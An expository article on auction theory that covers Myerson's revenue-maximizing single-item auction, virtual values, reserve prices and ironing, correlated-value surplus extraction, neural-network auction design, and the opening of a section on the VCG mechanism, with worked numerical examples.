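# Myerson's auction, the VCG mechanism, and selling items separately or as a bundle

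## Private values, truthful auctions and expected revenue

Optimal auction design is the study of how a seller can earn the most from buyers without knowing what they are willing to pay. For a single item, Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, solved this problem for a wide class of cases by describing an auction that earns at least as much on average as any other way of selling. But Chen and Gui (2025), in *A Tale of Two Monopolies*, call the problem with two or more items "notoriously difficult" and note that even simple-looking cases with two items remain poorly understood after decades of research.

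Sellers and researchers therefore use simpler methods. They can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which gives the items to whoever values them most, run Myerson's auction separately for each item, or run it once for a bundle of all the items. In recent years, computer scientists have also trained neural networks to design multi-item auctions, and they often judge these auctions by how much more revenue they raise than the older methods. Such comparisons require a model that specifies what the bidders want and what the seller knows.

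### The seller and the bidders

A seller has one or more indivisible items, which are worth nothing to her if she keeps them. Each bidder has a value for each item, the most he would pay for it. He knows his own values, but the seller knows only the probability distribution they are drawn from, which she may have estimated from past sales.

Values are also private in the sense that a bidder who learned what someone else would pay would not change his mind about what the item is worth to him. Myerson illustrates this with a painting. Learning how much another bidder enjoys looking at it gives a bidder no reason to enjoy it more or less himself. But if the other bidder has inside information on whether the painting is an old master or a copy, his willingness to pay is evidence of its quality. Myerson's paper allows for some effects of this second kind, but the usual multi-item model leaves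 them out.

A bidder is risk neutral and wants to maximize his value minus his payment, so a half chance of an item worth 10 to him is worth 5. With several items on sale, the model also needs a rule for the value of a set. An additive bidder values a set at the sum of his values for the single items. If he values one at 3 and another at 4, he values the pair at 7. Additivity rules out a bidder who can use only one of the items and so values the pair at 4, and a collector of matching sets who might value it above 7. Ben Moshe, Hart and Nisan (2022), in *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, observe that finding the best way to sell is extremely complex even with additive bidders, for whom owning one item never changes what another is worth.

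Unless stated otherwise, bidders are additive and all values are independent, across bidders and across items. One bidder's value therefore gives no information about another's, and a bidder's value for one item gives no information about his value for another. This is often false. For example, people who like one painting by an artist tend to like the next. Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, acknowledges that theorists often assume independent bidders because it makes the theory workable, not because they literally believe it.

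A mechanism is a rule that turns the bids into an allocation of the items and a payment from each bidder. The allocation may be random, as long as the bidders' probabilities of receiving any given item add up to at most 1. Welfare is the total value that the bidders place on what they receive, and revenue is the total they pay. Welfare excludes payments because they only move money from the bidders to the seller. The seller knows the distributions of the bidders' values but not the values themselves, so she compares mechanisms by their average welfare or revenue. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2026) accordingly define both as expectations over the bidders' values.

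### What it means for an auction to be truthful

Bidders need not bid their values. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid, so anyone who bids his full value gains nothing by winning. Hartline (2016), a textbook manuscript on mechanism design, analyzes the case of two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If one bids half his value, a bid of b (up to 1/2) by the other wins with probability 2b. If the other's value is v, his expected gain is (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2. So each bidder does best to bid half his value if the other does the same.

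The seller could instead ask both bidders for their values and promise to enter half of each reported value as that bidder's bid in the first-price auction. Reporting honestly is then each bidder's best choice on average, provided the other bidder is honest too. A mechanism with this property is called Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC).

The guarantee does not hold for a bidder who knows his rival's report. Suppose his value is 0.8 and the rival reports 0.2. If he reports truthfully, he wins the item and pays 0.4. If he knew the rival's report, he could report 0.3, still win, and pay only 0.15. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), or strategyproof, if bidding one's true values is best whatever the others bid. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. His bid affects whether he wins but not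 the price he pays if he does.

For bidders to be willing to take part, an auction must also be individually rational, meaning that a truthful bidder does at least as well as by staying away. Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, defines two versions, matching the two kinds of truthfulness. In the strong version, a truthful bidder is never worse off, whatever the other bidders' values. In the Bayesian version, a truthful bidder may be worse off in some cases but not on average.

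With a single buyer there are no other bids to average over, and DSIC and BIC come to the same thing. Write q(x) for the probabilities with which a buyer who reports the values x receives each item, and s(x) for his payment. Both conditions then fit on two lines:

- Truthfulness: q(x)·x − s(x) ≥ q(y)·x − s(y) for all true values x and all false reports y.
- Individual rationality: q(x)·x − s(x) ≥ 0 for all x.

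Hartline prefers DSIC where it is available, because it assumes less about the bidders. Each has to know only his own value, whereas in a BIC mechanism he must also know how the others' values are distributed. For one item and independent bidders, the best DSIC auction earns as much as the best BIC auction, but for several items it can earn less. Yao solves a case with two bidders and two items in which every value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The best DSIC mechanism earns 3.125 and the best BIC mechanism 3.1875, or 2% more. *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* (2014), an earlier paper of Yao's, shows that with independent bidders no BIC mechanism earns more than nine times the best DSIC revenue.

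The assumption that bidders' values are independent matters here. Yao recalls a result of Crémer and McLean that when values are correlated across bidders, the gap is unbounded, even for one item.

Many auctions that neural networks learn are DSIC only approximately. Researchers then report their regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting.

### Why it is enough to study truthful auctions

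Sellers could run many kinds of auctions, including ones with several rounds, entry fees or coded bids. By the revelation principle, any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium is also the outcome of some mechanism in which people truthfully state their values. It is therefore enough to study truthful mechanisms.

The proof generalizes the halving trick. In any equilibrium of an auction, each participant has a bidding plan, and nobody can gain by departing from his plan alone. The seller can instead ask participants for their values, work out the bid each one's plan prescribes, and enter it for him. Truthful reports then produce the same outcome as before. If a bidder could gain by lying to the seller, he could have gained in the original auction by, in Myerson's words, "lying to himself". The same construction turns an auction with dominant strategies into a DSIC mechanism. The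 Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits Allan Gibbard with the first version, in 1973, and several researchers, including Myerson, with independently extending it to Bayesian equilibrium.

The principle concerns one chosen equilibrium, and the same rules may have other equilibria with worse outcomes. Hartline adds that the principle can fail when bidders learn their values only over time, or when the seller does not know the distribution and so cannot work out how people would have bid.

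### Every truthful auction is a menu

A truthful mechanism can also be described as offering each bidder a menu, which is often the more useful description when there are several items. With the other bids fixed, the menu lists every allocation the bidder could obtain by some bid, together with what he would pay. The same allocation cannot appear at two prices, since a bidder facing the higher price would switch to the bid that gets him the lower one. A truthful bid must get him the entry he likes best, or he would bid something else. The menu may depend on the others' bids but not on his own, which only selects an entry from it.

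*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), a paper on training neural networks to write such menus, traces this result to Peter Hammond in 1979. Individual rationality means that every menu has at least one entry that leaves the bidder no worse off, such as receiving nothing and paying nothing. In the second-price auction, each bidder's menu has two entries: the item at the highest bid among the others, or nothing at no charge.

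Ben Moshe and colleagues give an example with one buyer and two items, in which the first item costs 1.5, the second costs 2, and the pair costs 3. A buyer with values 1.2 and 2.1 would gain 0.1 from the second item alone and 0.3 from the pair, so he takes the pair. A buyer with values 0.5 and 2.4 takes only the second item. In both cases the buyer chooses from a menu of prices and doesn't have to report his values. Menus may also include lotteries, which give an item with a probability between 0 and 1.

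When there are several bidders, each picks his favourite entry from his own menu, and the picks must be compatible. If Ann picks the first item and Ben picks both items, the seller has promised the first item twice. She cannot fix this by reducing both shares until they fit, because Ann's share would then depend on Ben's choice, which depends on his menu, which Ann's bid helped to set. Ann could then gain by bidding strategically. For a mechanism built from menus to be DSIC, the choices must be compatible for every combination of bids. This problem does not arise with one buyer, which is one reason theorists know so much more about that case.

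### One buyer, one item

In the simplest case, a seller has one item and one buyer, whose value for it is uniform between 0 and 1. Leaving lotteries aside, the seller chooses only a price p, and the buyer buys if his value is at least p. If F(p) is the probability that his value is below p, the seller's expected revenue is p(1 − F(p)), which for the uniform distribution is p(1 − p). The derivative, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = 1/2, so the best price is 1/2 and the expected revenue is 1/4.

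The buyer's expected value is 1/2. A seller who knew each buyer's value could charge exactly that amount and earn 1/2 on average. A seller who doesn't know it earns half as much, 1/4.

| Price | Revenue | Value lost because the buyer walks away | Gain the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Every row adds up to 1/2. At the best price, half of the missing revenue is the value of the item to buyers who would have paid less than 1/2 and so don't get it. The other half is kept by buyers who would have paid more than 1/2. The seller cannot reduce both losses at once. Raising the price from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces buyers' gains by 0.045 but excludes buyers whose values account for 0.055. Myerson's auction handles the same trade-off among many bidders by replacing each value with a lower "virtual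 value", which accounts for the profit that the seller must leave to buyers with higher values.

With one item, the seller cannot earn more than the best posted price by adding lotteries to the menu. Suppose she offers a half chance of the item for 0.2, or the item for certain at 0.5. Buyers with values between 0.4 and 0.6 take the lottery, those above 0.6 take the certain item, and revenue is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24. She would earn the same by tossing a coin between posted prices of 0.4 and 0.6. Any menu for one item is equivalent to a random choice among posted prices, as Roughgarden notes, so its revenue is an average of the revenues from those prices and cannot exceed the highest of them. This argument does not work with two items.

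### Aims that pull apart

A price of zero is efficient here because the buyer always gets the item, which the seller has no use for, but it brings in no revenue. The price that maximizes expected revenue leaves the item unsold half the time. Revenue and efficient allocation therefore conflict even with one bidder and one item.

Maximizing welfare and maximizing revenue also differ in how much the seller must know. Roughgarden points out that a seller who cares only about welfare never regrets a price of zero, whatever the buyer's value. A seller who wants revenue almost always wishes afterwards that she had charged a different price. Her best price depends on the distribution of values. If values were uniform between 0 and 10, a price of 1/2 would earn 0.475 and a price of 5 would earn 2.5. No auction earns the most under every distribution, so the theory assumes that the seller knows the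 distribution. Hartline (2010), in *Approximation in Mechanism Design*, regards this assumption as a serious weakness, because the optimal mechanism then depends on fine details that no real seller knows.

The seller needs less information to use the simple methods. To price items separately for a single additive buyer, she needs to know the distribution of each item's value but not how the values depend on each other. To price the bundle, she needs only the distribution of the total value. She can run the VCG mechanism without knowing any distribution.

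Simplicity is also valuable. A buyer can easily understand a single price, whereas Chen and Gui point to distributions for two items under which the best menu has infinitely many entries. A seller who uses a complicated auction to raise more revenue may therefore have to give up something else they care about, such as a menu people can read or a guarantee that honest bidding is always safe.

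## Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction for one item

With one buyer, the seller only had to choose a price, but with several bidders she needs a rule that determines, for every combination of bids, who gets the item and what everyone pays. There are too many such rules to compare one by one. Myerson simplified the problem by showing that in a truthful auction, the rule for choosing the winner almost completely determines the payments, so the seller only has to decide who should win.

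### Why the choice of winner fixes the payments

Take one bidder and suppose the others bid truthfully. Let Q(v) be his chance of winning if he reports v, and U(v) his expected gain if his value is v and he reports it. For simplicity, let the lowest possible value be 0.

A bidder with value v could pretend that his value is s. He would then win as often, and pay as much on average, as a bidder whose value really is s, but each win would be worth v − s more to him. Truthfulness therefore requires

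U(v) ≥ U(s) + (v − s) Q(s).

The same condition must hold with v and s exchanged. If v is the higher value, the two conditions together give

(v − s) Q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s) Q(v).

The outer terms show that Q(s) ≤ Q(v), so a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning. And as s moves towards v, the outer terms close in on each other, so a bidder's gain must grow with his value at exactly the rate Q(v). (With several items, a bidder's values can change in many directions at once, and this step no longer settles the problem.) Adding up the growth from 0 gives

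U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(z) dz.

The bidder's expected payment is the value he expects to receive, v × Q(v), minus his gain U(v). The seller will set U(0) to zero, because if she gave something to a bidder who doesn't want the item, she would have to give the same to everyone else. Q then completely determines the expected payment. Myerson also proves the converse, that if Q never falls as the bid rises, these payments make the auction truthful and individually rational.

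When the auction involves no lottery and the other bids are fixed, a bidder loses below some threshold t and wins above it. By the formula, a winner's gain is v − t, so he pays t, the lowest bid with which he would still have won.

It also follows that two auctions with the same winner in every case earn the same on average, provided that bidders with the lowest value gain nothing, so a seller can earn more only by changing who wins. For example, suppose there are two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The second-price auction earns the lower value, which averages 1/3. In the first-price auction, each bidder bids half his value, so the seller earns half the higher value. The higher value averages 2/3, so average revenue is again 1/3.

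### From values to virtual values

To find the revenue from one bidder, average his payment over all his possible values. The first part is the average of v × Q(v). The second part, his average gain, is easier to calculate in a different order. The chance Q(z) adds to the gain of every bidder whose value is above z, and the probability of such a value is 1 − F(z). The average gain is therefore the integral of Q(z)(1 − F(z)). If f is the density of the values, the two parts combine into

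expected payment = ∫ Q(v) [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)] f(v) dv.

The expression in square brackets is the virtual value. If the seller lets bidders with value v win more often, she can charge them more, but bidders with higher values then gain more from bidding as if their value were v, so she must charge those bidders less. The correction (1 − F(v))/f(v) accounts for this loss by dividing the probability that a bidder's value exceeds v by the density at v. Summing the formula over all bidders shows that the expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, counting zero when the item stays unsold.

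The case of one buyer with a value uniform between 0 and 1 confirms this. Since F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1. At a price of 1/2, the buyer takes the item if their value is at least 1/2, which happens with probability 1/2. The average virtual value in that range is also 1/2, so the expected virtual value of the sale is 1/4, equal to the revenue found earlier. At a price of zero, the item also goes to buyers with negative virtual values, and the average drops to zero. The equality holds only on average. At a price of 1/2, buyers with values of 0.6 and 1 both pay 1/2, although their virtual values are 0.2 and 1.

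If the bidders' value distributions are regular, the seller maximizes her expected revenue by giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided that value is not negative, and charging him the lowest bid that would still have won. Regularity ensures that a higher bid never lowers a bidder's virtual value, so raising a bid never turns a win into a loss, and the auction is truthful.

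The derivation used only each bidder's average chance of winning, so the bound on revenue applies to all BIC auctions. The auction that achieves this bound is DSIC, so with one item the maximum revenue is the same whether we require BIC or DSIC.

### Reserve prices

Suppose two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. A bidder with value v has virtual value 2v − 1, so the higher bidder has the higher virtual value, and a bidder's virtual value is non-negative when v is at least 1/2. Myerson's auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. The higher bidder wins if he bids at least 1/2, and he pays the larger of the other bid and 1/2.

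| Values | Probability | Average revenue without a reserve | Average revenue with a reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Overall | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The reserve prevents a sale when both values are below it, but it doubles the average price when only one value is above it. Overall, it raises expected revenue by a quarter, from 1/3 to 5/12.

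The best reserve is the value at which the virtual value reaches zero, so it does not depend on the number of bidders, as Bulow and Roberts (1989) note in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*. But the reserve matters less as the number of bidders grows. With n uniform bidders, the chance that all their values fall below 1/2 is (1/2)ⁿ, and the revenue gained from the reserve shrinks from 1/12 with two bidders to 1/32 with three and 1/80 with four.

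### When the lower value should win

If the bidders' distributions differ, a reserve price is not enough to maximize revenue. Suppose the first bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the second's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2v₁ − 1 and 2v₂ − 2, so the first faces a reserve of 1/2 and the second a reserve of 1. If both bid above their reserves, the second bidder wins only if 2v₂ − 2 exceeds 2v₁ − 1, which means he must bid more than 1/2 above the first.

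Suppose the first bidder values the item at 0.8 and the second at 1.2. Their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first bidder wins despite valuing the item less. He pays 0.7, the lowest bid that would have won. The lower-value bidder wins with probability 1/8, and nobody wins with probability 1/4.

The seller accepts these losses because the handicap makes the second bidder pay more when his value is high. If he could win with 1.2 against a rival at 0.8, he would pay no more than 1.2 even when his value was 1.9. Myerson describes the handicap as discouraging bidders with high upper limits from understating their values. In this example, the optimal auction earns about 0.646 on average, compared with 0.557 for a second-price auction with the best single reserve (0.75) and 0.417 for one without a reserve.

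Bulow and Roberts give a more extreme example, in which bidder A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and bidder B's is uniform between 10 and 30, so B always values the item more. An ordinary ascending auction earns 5 on average, and adding the best minimum bid, 15, raises that to 11.25. The optimal auction earns about 12.08 and gives the item to A almost 19% of the time. For example, if A's value is 8 and B's is 17, A wins and pays 7.

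The seller can count on the extra revenue only if the seller can prevent A from reselling the item to B, who would gladly buy it, and can keep a promise not to hold another auction when the first one fails. Bulow and Roberts state both assumptions explicitly.

### Virtual value as marginal revenue, and ironing

Economists had long before solved the similar problem of a monopolist who charges different prices in different markets. Bulow and Roberts show that the two problems are almost the same. They treat the probability q = 1 − F(p) that a bidder accepts a price p as the quantity sold at that price, so revenue is R(q) = q × p. To sell more often, the seller must lower the price, and she then earns less from those who would have bought anyway. The slope of R is the marginal revenue, which at price v equals v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), the virtual value. A monopolist with limited stock serves the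 customers with the highest marginal revenue first, and Myerson's auction does the same with bidders.

In these terms, a distribution is regular if marginal revenue never rises as the quantity grows, which means the revenue curve R(q) is concave. Bulow and Roberts's example of an irregular distribution is a bidder whose value lies between 20 and 60 with probability 0.8 and between 60 and 100 with probability 0.2, spread evenly within each range. His virtual value is 2v − 70 below 60 and 2v − 100 above it, so it falls from 50 to 20 as his value passes 60. If the item went to the bidder with the highest virtual value, a bidder might win with a bid of 59 and lose with 61, so a bidder with value 61 would bid 59.

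Before comparing the bidders, Myerson applies a remedy now known as ironing. On this bidder's revenue curve, a price of 70 sells with probability 0.15 and earns 10.5, and a price of 55 sells with probability 0.30 and earns 16.5. To sell with probability 0.20, the seller could charge 60 and earn 12. But if she charged 70 two thirds of the time and 55 one third of the time, she would sell with the same probability and earn 12.5. The straight line between the points for 70 and 55 therefore lies above the original curve, and the seller can reach every point on it by randomizing between the two prices.

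Ironing replaces the dip with this line. The line has a constant slope of (16.5 − 10.5)/(0.30 − 0.15) = 40, so every value between 55 and 70 receives the same ironed virtual value, 40, which is the average of the original virtual values over that range. Values outside the range keep their original virtual values. The ironed virtual value never falls as the bidder's value rises, and giving the item to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value is truthful and optimal.

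Ties are now common, since two such bidders may both have values between 55 and 70. Myerson breaks ties at random, and the winner pays 55. A bidder with a value above 70 who meets a rival in the tied range pays 62.5. At that price, a bidder with a value of exactly 70 would be indifferent between winning for certain and having a half chance of winning at 55. Breaking ties by any fixed order, such as alphabetical order, would earn the same expected revenue.

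### One more bidder or the best reserve

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, show that if bidders have independent values from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the best possible auction with n. A seller who runs a second-price auction with no reserve therefore gains at least as much from finding another bidder as from studying the bidders' distribution to design the best auction.

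The table shows average revenue for bidders with uniform values between 0 and 1.

| Bidders | Second-price auction, no reserve | Myerson's auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.613 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.672 |

Three bidders with no reserve bring in 1/2, more than the 5/12 from two bidders with the best reserve. Likewise, four bidders with no reserve bring in more than three with the best reserve.

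Shah, in *CSC304 Lecture 12*, gives a short proof that the second-price auction with n + 1 bidders earns at least as much as Myerson's auction with n. Consider an auction that runs Myerson's auction with the first n bidders and, if the item remains unsold, gives it to the last bidder for free. This auction always sells the item, and it earns exactly what Myerson's auction earns with n bidders. Among auctions that always sell the item, the second-price auction earns the most, because it always picks the bidder with the highest value and therefore the highest virtual value.

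The theorem also limits how much revenue a seller can lose by ignoring the distribution. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, shows that the second-price auction with n such bidders earns at least 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue, which is 90% for ten bidders.

Bulow and Klemperer apply the result to company takeovers. In 1993 Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom although it knew that QVC wanted to bid. The terms gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if another buyer won. The boards argued that by shutting out rivals, Paramount had obtained a higher price than it could have expected from an open auction. Delaware's courts sided with QVC, and Bulow and Klemperer agree with the courts because one more bidder is usually worth more than negotiating skill.

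But the extra bidder must be serious, meaning that his value is at least the seller's own. Selling to one uniform bidder at the best price earns 1/4. An auction between him and a second bidder who is serious only with probability p earns p/3, so p must be at least 3/4 for the auction to do as well. The bidders' values must also come from the same distribution. If they come from different regular distributions, a seller who adds a duplicate of one existing bidder may earn less than the old optimum. The paper *Beyond Regularity* (2024) puts the fraction of that optimum she can be sure of between 11% and 69%. For several items, *A Bulow-Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (2026) proves a related result about bundles.

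### What the seller has to know

Myerson's auction calculates virtual values from the distributions of the bidders' values, and the seller may get these distributions wrong. Myerson points out that the auction remains truthful and individually rational whatever densities the seller uses, and that only her revenue suffers from a mistake.

Setting the reserve too high loses more revenue than setting it too low by the same amount when there are two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1]. With a reserve of r, the average revenue is 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³. Any positive reserve below 3/4 earns more than no reserve, and a seller who sets 0.4 or 0.6 instead of the optimal 0.5 loses little. At 0.9, revenue falls to 0.17, about half of what she would earn with no reserve.

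A seller with one buyer can earn at least half of the optimal expected revenue by posting the value of one randomly chosen earlier buyer as the price, if both buyers' values come from the same regular distribution. In a second-price auction between two such buyers, each faces a price equal to the other's value. By Bulow and Klemperer's theorem, the two together pay at least as much on average as one buyer would at the best posted price, and by symmetry each pays half of that total on average. For the uniform distribution, the seller with one buyer earns 1/6 instead of the optimal 1/4. Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, cite a similar guarantee that a seller in an auction earns at least a quarter of the optimum by using one sample from each bidder's regular distribution as that bidder's reserve.

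With no data, guarantees are much weaker. If the seller knows only that a buyer's value lies between 1 and h, Hartline reports that she can guarantee at most a fraction 1/(1 + ln h) of the optimal revenue, which she does by drawing her price at random from a suitable distribution. For h = 100 that is about 18%, while a fixed price of 1 would guarantee only 1%.

### Correlated values

The other limit is that the result assumes bidders' values are independent. Myerson included an example in which they are correlated. Two bidders each value an item at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. The higher value averages 70, so no individually rational auction could earn more on average. A second-price auction earns an average of 40 without a reserve and 66⅔ with a reserve of 100.

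The seller can earn the full 70 by using the correlation between the bidders' values. She sells at 100 whenever somebody reports 100. A bidder who reports 10 must also accept a side bet, in which he pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. If his value really is 10, the other's is 10 with probability 2/3, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A bidder with value 100 who reports 10 faces the opposite odds and expects to lose 15 on the bet, which cancels the 15 he could expect to gain from getting the item cheaply.

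Myerson's version is only BIC, and it has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim 10, so the seller gives the item away and pays out 20. In work published in 1985 and 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean found a version in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. Their 1988 paper, *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, characterizes exactly when such auctions exist.

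In the dominant-strategy version, as Fu and colleagues explain, the seller runs a second-price auction and also charges each bidder an amount that depends only on the other bids. Since bidders cannot influence their own charges, truthful bidding remains their best strategy. The seller sets the charges so that, for each value a bidder might have, the average charge equals the bidder's average gain from the auction.

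In Myerson's example, a bidder with value 10 gains nothing from the second-price auction, and a bidder with value 100 gains 30 on average. The seller can add a charge that depends on the other bidder's bid. Each bidder pays an extra 60 when the other bids 100 and receives 30 when the other bids 10. This charge averages 0 for a bidder with value 10 and 30 for a bidder with value 100, which equals each bidder's average gain from the auction. The seller earns an average of 40 from the auction and 30 from the charges, for a total of 70.

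For each value a bidder may have, he assigns a list of probabilities to the others' values. In general, the method works if these lists are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted combination of the rest. If the bidders' values are independent, all the lists are identical, so a bidder's average charge cannot vary with his value, and the method fails.

The result is less useful than its easily met condition suggests. Bidders gain from taking part only on average. In the example, a bidder with value 10 who meets a rival with value 100 pays 60 and gets nothing. The weaker the correlation, the larger these charges. If the two values agreed 51% of the time instead of two thirds, each bidder would pay about 1,125 whenever the other bid 100, for an item worth at most 100. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites an earlier proof that the seller can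 no longer capture the full surplus if bidders are risk averse or cannot pay unlimited losses. The charges also depend on precise knowledge of the joint distribution, and *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) calls the mechanisms "primarily theoretical" for that reason.

If no truthful bidder may ever lose money, the seller must accept less revenue. Fu and colleagues describe a simple auction by Amir Ronen that earns at least half of the optimal revenue under this restriction. The seller rejects everyone except the highest bidder and offers him the item at the price that maximizes expected revenue, given the other bids and the fact that his is the highest.

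### Approximating the optimum with a neural network

In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) try to get much more than half of the optimal revenue. They look for auctions that are DSIC, never leave a truthful bidder worse off and use no lotteries. With three or more correlated bidders, even approximating the best such auction is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every distribution.

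When bidders' values are correlated, each bidder's virtual value can be calculated from the distribution of his value given the other bids. But an auction that gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value may then not be truthful. A bidder who raises his bid also changes his rivals' virtual values, and one of them may overtake him, so that he loses by bidding more. Ironing cannot fix this, because it averages over a range of a bidder's values on the assumption that his rivals' virtual values stay fixed while his own changes.

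Guo and colleagues instead train a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 nodes, to imitate this rule. They use a variant of the virtual value that is never negative and set the reserve prices afterwards. The original rule tends to violate truthfulness only in small patches of the space of possible bids, so a network this small can learn the broad pattern without reproducing those patches. They then use an exact optimization program to search for any case in which a bidder wins with one bid and loses with a higher one. If there are none, the auction is exactly DSIC. If there are some, they train the network further on those cases or raise the winner's price to a level above which he always wins. Finally, they raise each price to the most profitable level given the other bids.

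No auction of the required kind can earn more than the untruthful rule that the network imitates would earn if everyone bid honestly. The table shows the average percentage by which different auctions fall short of this upper bound. RegretNet is a neural network that learns allocations and payments together, and the version in the table is one that Guo and colleagues made exactly truthful.

| Distributions | Guo and colleagues | RegretNet, made truthful | Second price, best reserve | Myerson, ignoring correlation |
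|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, synthetic | 0.26 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 3 bidders, synthetic | 0.36 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 5 bidders, synthetic | 0.87 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 bidders, auction and market data | 2.0 | – | 22 | 30 |

Guo and colleagues tested 65 distributions. Seven of them, built from magic squares, isolate the effect of correlation, because each bidder's value alone is uniform between 0 and 1. A seller who ignored the correlation would use a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. The new method earns 1% to 7% more than that auction. They also constructed two distributions on which imitation should work badly, and there they needed the repairs as well. On one of these, the best of 100 training runs earned 0.463 with repairs, and the best run that needed no repairs earned 0.452. The second-price auction earned 0.381.

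The synthetic results are convincing, since the upper bound leaves almost no room for a better auction. The much larger gains on real data are weaker evidence. One of the three data sets has only 13 auctions, all for used Palm handhelds on eBay with the same two bidders. Another has 744 hourly electricity auctions in which one producer's offers were always higher than the other's, so the second-highest bid did little to raise the price. In the third, with 5,711 auctions for the right to build blocks on the Ethereum network, the two bidders competed closely, and the new method earned only 8% more than a second-price auction with the best reserve. Guo and colleagues treat the recorded bids as true values and test each auction on the same distribution they used to design it. A real seller would have to estimate that distribution from past sales, and if the bidders' values were correlated, she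 would need to know how they vary together.

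## The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism and its revenue

Unlike Myerson's auction, the VCG mechanism works for any number of items, and the seller does not need to know how the bidders' values are distributed. It generalizes the second-price auction and maximizes welfare rather than revenue. The seller's revenue depends on how strongly the bidders compete for the same items, and it can be zero.

### The rule

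Each bidder reports a value for every set of items he might receive. The seller picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and then charges each bidder the loss that his presence causes the others. To find that loss for bidder i, let Oᵢ(a) be the total value that everyone except i reports for allocation a, and let c be the allocation she picks. Bidder i pays

pᵢ = maxₐ Oᵢ(a) − Oᵢ(c),

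which is the most the others could have had without him, minus what they get with him there.

Suppose two identical items are for sale. Ann reports a value of 12 for one item and 13 for both, and Ben reports 12 for one and 20 for both. Giving each of them one item yields the highest total value, 24. Without Ann, Ben would win both items and get a value of 20 instead of 12, so Ann pays 8. Without Ben, Ann would get 13 instead of 12, so Ben pays 1. Ausubel and Milgrom (2004) use this example in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, where they ask why economists admire the mechanism but sellers so rarely use it. One small reason is that its prices can seem unfair. Ann and Ben bid the same amount for a single item and each won one, but Ann pays eight times as much.

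The mechanism has three names because three economists arrived at it from different problems. Vickrey analyzed the second-price auction in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) and extended it to several identical units. A bidder who wins two units pays the sum of his rivals' two highest losing bids. If those were 12 and 11, he pays 23. Vickrey also considered a public agency that would buy a good from all its producers and sell it to all its users on similar terms. Everyone would report honestly, but the agency would pay out more than it took in, and Vickrey doubted that the benefits could justify the cost.

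*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) studies goods that people share, where everyone is tempted to understate what the good is worth to them and let others pay. Under Clarke's scheme, each person pays a fixed charge that depends only on other people's reports, plus or minus the net cost to others of the change that his report makes to the amount supplied. Contributions always cover the cost of supply and may exceed it. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) presents a related scheme. Economists later combined these ideas with Vickrey's auction to create a mechanism that can sell different items to bidders, whatever values they place on sets of them.

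### Why truthful bidding is best

Let vᵢ(a) be bidder i's true value for what he receives in allocation a. If the seller picks c, his gain is

vᵢ(c) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(c) + Oᵢ(c)] − maxₐ Oᵢ(a).

His report has no effect on the last term. It affects the bracket only by changing which allocation the seller picks. If he reports truthfully, the seller picks the allocation that maximizes this bracket, so no other report can do better. This is true whatever the others report, so VCG is DSIC.

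The mechanism is also individually rational. The seller could give bidder i nothing and the others their best allocation, so the bracket is at least maxₐ Oᵢ(a). A truthful bidder gains the amount by which he raises the total value, and this amount cannot be negative.

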